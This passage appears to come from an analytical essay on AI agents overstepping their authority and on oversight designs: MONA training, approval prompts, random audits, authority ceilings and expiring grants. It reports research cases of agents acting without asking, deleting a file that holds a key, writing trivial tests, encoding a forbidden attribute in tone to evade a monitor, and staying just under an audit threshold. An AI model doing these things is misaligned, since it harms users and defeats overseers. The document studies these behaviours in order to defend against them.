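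The separation is hard to maintain because the same weights produce the work and the questions. Bao and colleagues rewarded only completed tasks, and their agents still began to act without confirmation. A person or model also has to decide what the user authorised. Checking technical permissions isn't enough, since several participants in Salerno and colleagues' study described agents that did more than the task required while staying in their permitted workspace.

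### MONA and the careless overseer

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to use one step to set up a dishonest gain in another. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, removes that credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each step with

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

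The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what happens. An agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for how thoroughly the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

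In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not, although it had the same monitor and the same rewards for each step.

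In the third experiment, a simple game, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box falling, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, based on the released data, that ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA eliminated it and achieved the intended result 99.9% of the time.

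That overseer had perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues found that a less accurate one could still work in the game, although the agent then had to plan further ahead to do well. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or how to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

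MONA doesn't make a careless overseer more careful. Deleting .env.old takes one step, and MONA rewards that step if the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent a bad action that earns a high reward on its own. Ignoring outcomes could make matters worse, because an overseer who objects to 17% of overreach at the time will penalize it less often than users who later discover half the damage.

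MONA would help against an agent that learns to make its user careless, for example by asking fifty trivial questions before a risky one. The agent benefits from that carelessness at a later step, so training with MONA would not reward the trivial questions for producing it. But users can also become careless because the agent does good work, and MONA has no effect on that.

Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with the use of hindsight. In a variation on the loan experiment, they let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the overseer's estimate. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy. MONA excludes outcomes because an agent may learn to manipulate them. But hindsight can expose damage that a person can't foresee, and for today's coding agents such damage is probably the greater risk. Farquhar and colleagues considered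 MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

### Fewer questions in better places

An agent that asks too little could ask more often, but each question takes the user's time. Zhong and colleagues found that some users switched to automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

More prompts also achieve little if people approve the wrong things. In Yan's experiment, 148 overreaching actions went ahead in the group with standing rules. Participants approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

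Better approval prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

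The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about such requests, using four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
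| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, although these were far more common than in ordinary use and so gave them good reason to stay alert. At 33 seconds each, a hundred such prompts would take the user nearly an hour.

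Software can use the same information without interrupting anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, and the agent completed only slightly fewer harmless tasks. The tests differed from those in the human study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with Anthropic's comparison of its automatic reviewer with human testers.

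An agent can still ask for approval where a person's review is useful. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are risky. The risky ones include 40 cases of overreach, and the other 900 include ten. If the agent asks about every action in one long session, and users catch 17% of overreach at first but only 5% after 50 prompts, they will catch about three of the 50 cases. If it asks only about the risky actions, and spreads them over enough sessions that users' attention doesn't fall, they will catch about seven. A tenth of the questions would prevent more than twice as much overreach, provided that attention falls within a session as Anthropic's figures suggest.

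*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to ask for approval. It can ask the user to approve a whole plan, or it can work freely in a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) and ask only when it needs something outside. Claude Code's rejection rates suggest that users read plans more carefully than single requests. But the sandbox would not have protected the database key, because .env.old was inside the folder the agent was allowed to change.

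For that file, a recycling bin would work better than a question. If the agent can only move files to a bin that keeps them for a month, it can tidy the folder without asking and the user can recover the key. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Questions are most useful when the user can't undo the action and knows something the agent doesn't.

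### Random audits

Users will still miss some overreach, and training updates will reinforce it. A developer can counter this by having someone other than the user check a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking.

Let a be the share of these actions that the auditor checks, and F the penalty for each overreach found, on top of any penalty from the user. The average penalty for acting without asking is a·p·F. With the careless user, acting earns 0.0745 more than asking, so asking becomes the better choice only if

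a·p·F > 0.0745

When p is 0.05, the penalty F must exceed 1.49/a, where a is the fraction of unasked actions the auditor checks. The penalty must be worth about 75 ordinary rewards if the auditor checks 2% of these actions, and about 15 if the auditor checks 10%.

These penalties would not make the agent ask about everything. Without audits, an agent with the careless user learns to ask only when an action has at least a 20% chance of being overreach. Either audit lowers that threshold to about 5%, so the agent still deletes temporary files without asking. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by asking a user who says yes to everything, so auditing actions taken without asking can make the agent ask more often even though the user still doesn't review its requests.

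Two audits with the same average penalty can affect training very differently. The table shows the chance that the auditor penalizes nothing in a batch of 500 unasked actions.

| Share of unasked actions audited | Penalty needed | Chance of no penalty in 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75 | 61% |
| 10% | 15 | 8% |
| 20% | 7.5 | 0.7% |

At a 2% audit rate, most batches therefore push the agent towards acting, as if there were no audits. A batch with one penalty pushes it away from acting about twice as hard as intended, and the update also discourages whatever else the agent did in the penalized session.

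Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, observed this effect in training. They trained a small language model to earn high scores from a reward model with known blind spots. They audited a random share of answers by using scores from two stronger reward models instead, and penalized the language model if the original score had been much too high. They increased the penalty as audits became rarer, to keep the audit rate times the penalty constant.

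Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. The figure was 67.2% with 2% audits and a fine rate of 50, and 71.4% with 20% audits and a fine rate of 5. The largest negative training signal was nearly four times as large with the rare fines as with the frequent ones, and Wang and colleagues think this noise explains part of the difference.

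They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. These worked about as well per audit as random ones, but the share of answers audited grew from 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. There was also a faint sign that the model was learning to keep the score gap just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which it could not do with random audits.

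Even partial audits can correct a faulty reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace a whole sequence of digits, but an automatic checker tested only the last two. Ordinary training increased the reward but made correct answers less common. Auditing a quarter of the answers and using the results to correct the updates made correct answers more common and reduced cheating. Both experiments used small models and tested the quality of answers, so they support the reasoning about audits but don't show that audits would curb an agent's overreach.

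### When the auditor makes mistakes

A company whose agents take a million unasked actions a day would have to review 20,000 of them for a 2% audit. At 33 seconds each, that is about 184 hours of work, so a model would probably do most of the reviewing and would make mistakes.

Suppose the penalty is 75 and the auditor wrongly flags 10% of the harmless actions it checks. Deleting a temporary file would reduce the agent's reward by 0.02 × 0.1 × 75 = 0.15 on average, although almost none of these deletions is overreach. Asking reduces the reward by only 0.1, so the agent would learn to ask before deleting any temporary file. A large penalty therefore requires an auditor with very few false alarms, and a way for people to overturn its decisions.

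An auditor who catches a random half of an agent's overreach can make up for the misses by doubling the penalty, but one who always misses the same kind teaches the agent to prefer that kind. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of checks on agents' completed runs, warns that monitors can miss violations without any visible sign. It recommends that a person read the original record before making a serious decision.

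Success at preventing violations can also weaken an auditor's incentive to check for them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an agent and an auditor that both learn from rewards. If each audit takes away 2% of the reward for catching a violation, auditing stops being worthwhile for the auditor once fewer than 2% of actions are violations. The auditor then audits less, and the agent can again gain from violations. In the simplest version of the model, a harsher penalty only reduces the amount of auditing needed to maintain the equilibrium, without changing how often the agent behaves well there.

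Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both sets of rewards during training. In a small programming system, this reduced the rate of confidently wrong code by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. It also kept the programmer from learning to decline almost every problem, which happened when they trained the programmer alone. For a company, a simpler safeguard is to fix the audit rate in advance and not let the auditor lower it after a run of good results.

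### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

Better rewards make overreach less likely but don't rule it out. Software outside the agent can block some actions however strongly training favours them. The user still has to decide how much more freedom to give an agent as it proves reliable.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a paper from July 2026, proposes "earned authority under a fixed ceiling". When the user gives the agent permission, the grant records three things: the most the agent may ever do under it, the smaller set of actions it may take now, and the changes to the agent or its task that the grant can survive. If B is the ceiling and P_prop is the authority proposed at some later time, the agent receives only the part that lies inside both:

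P = P_prop ∩ B

In the folder example, the ceiling might include reading, editing and moving files to a recoverable bin, but exclude permanent deletion. At first the agent could read and edit without asking, but would have to ask before moving a file to the bin. After enough good work, it could move files there without asking. If it then made a serious mistake, it could lose that freedom and later earn it back. No number of thumbs-ups would let it delete a file permanently, because only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling.

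The agent's record can reasonably influence how much freedom it has within a limit the user has already accepted. It can't justify raising that limit, because the agent helps produce the record. The agent may itself run the tests it passes, and its users may approve its work without looking. The record also can't show that the agent would resist a malicious instruction or that a new tool is safe.

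If the agent adds a network tool, writes itself a new instruction or moves from testing a program to releasing it, software suspends the grant unless the user's list of permitted changes includes that kind of change. For an agent whose weights change every five hours, the user would have to accept all such updates in advance or renew the grant almost five times a day.

The paper proves that the agent can't exceed the user's ceilings if software outside its control checks every protected action and knows the most that each action could do. The second condition is hard to meet for a command like "python3 setup.py", because the script could contain any code. The proof also doesn't cover overreach below the ceiling. A ceiling can be too high to protect much or low enough to interrupt useful work, and the paper doesn't measure how often either would happen.

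Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelopes make the boundary more specific. An envelope is a set of actions that an organisation approves in advance, and each action must fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and come from someone with authority. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and stops or refers the matter to a person when it is outside. In their example, an agent may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if the price rises by no more than $200. It should ask about a fare close to that limit, and it can't buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval. Such an envelope would have stopped the self-updating agent from replacing a user's flight with a non-refundable one.

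The agent needs more confidence for actions that could do more harm, so it may go ahead with a formatting change it is unsure about, but not a payment. The envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company may forbid the same person from both drafting and approving payments, and an agent could break that rule through two steps that are each permitted on their own. Armesto and Kolb haven't tested their scheme, and they warn that too many conditions could make an agent unusable.

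### Grants that run out

A permission that was reasonable when the user gave it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the market becomes unstable. The system lowers the agent's trading limit and gives its authority a new version number. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because its approval carries the old number. The agent's authority can recover when conditions improve, but never beyond the ceiling its owner set. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

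Grants can also expire after a fixed number of uses, as *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes. If 5% of an agent's deletions are overreach, a grant for 100 deletions allows about five overreaching ones before the user has to reconsider, while a permanent grant sets no limit. The 100-use grant also replaces 100 prompts with one. A use limit makes more sense than an expiry date, because a busy agent could do a lot of damage in a month.

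Users may renew grants as carelessly as they approve commands. A renewal request should therefore list what the agent did under the old grant, including any deletions the user reversed and any overreach an auditor found. If the user doesn't respond, the grant should lapse.

The same approach suits self-updating agents. An agent could immediately adopt a rule that restricts it, but would need a person's approval for a rule that lets it do more without asking. Rules that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together, so before the user decides, the developer's software could run the agent in a copy of the folder with all its rules in force, including the proposed one, and list every action it would newly take without asking. A user who saw .env.old on that list might well refuse.
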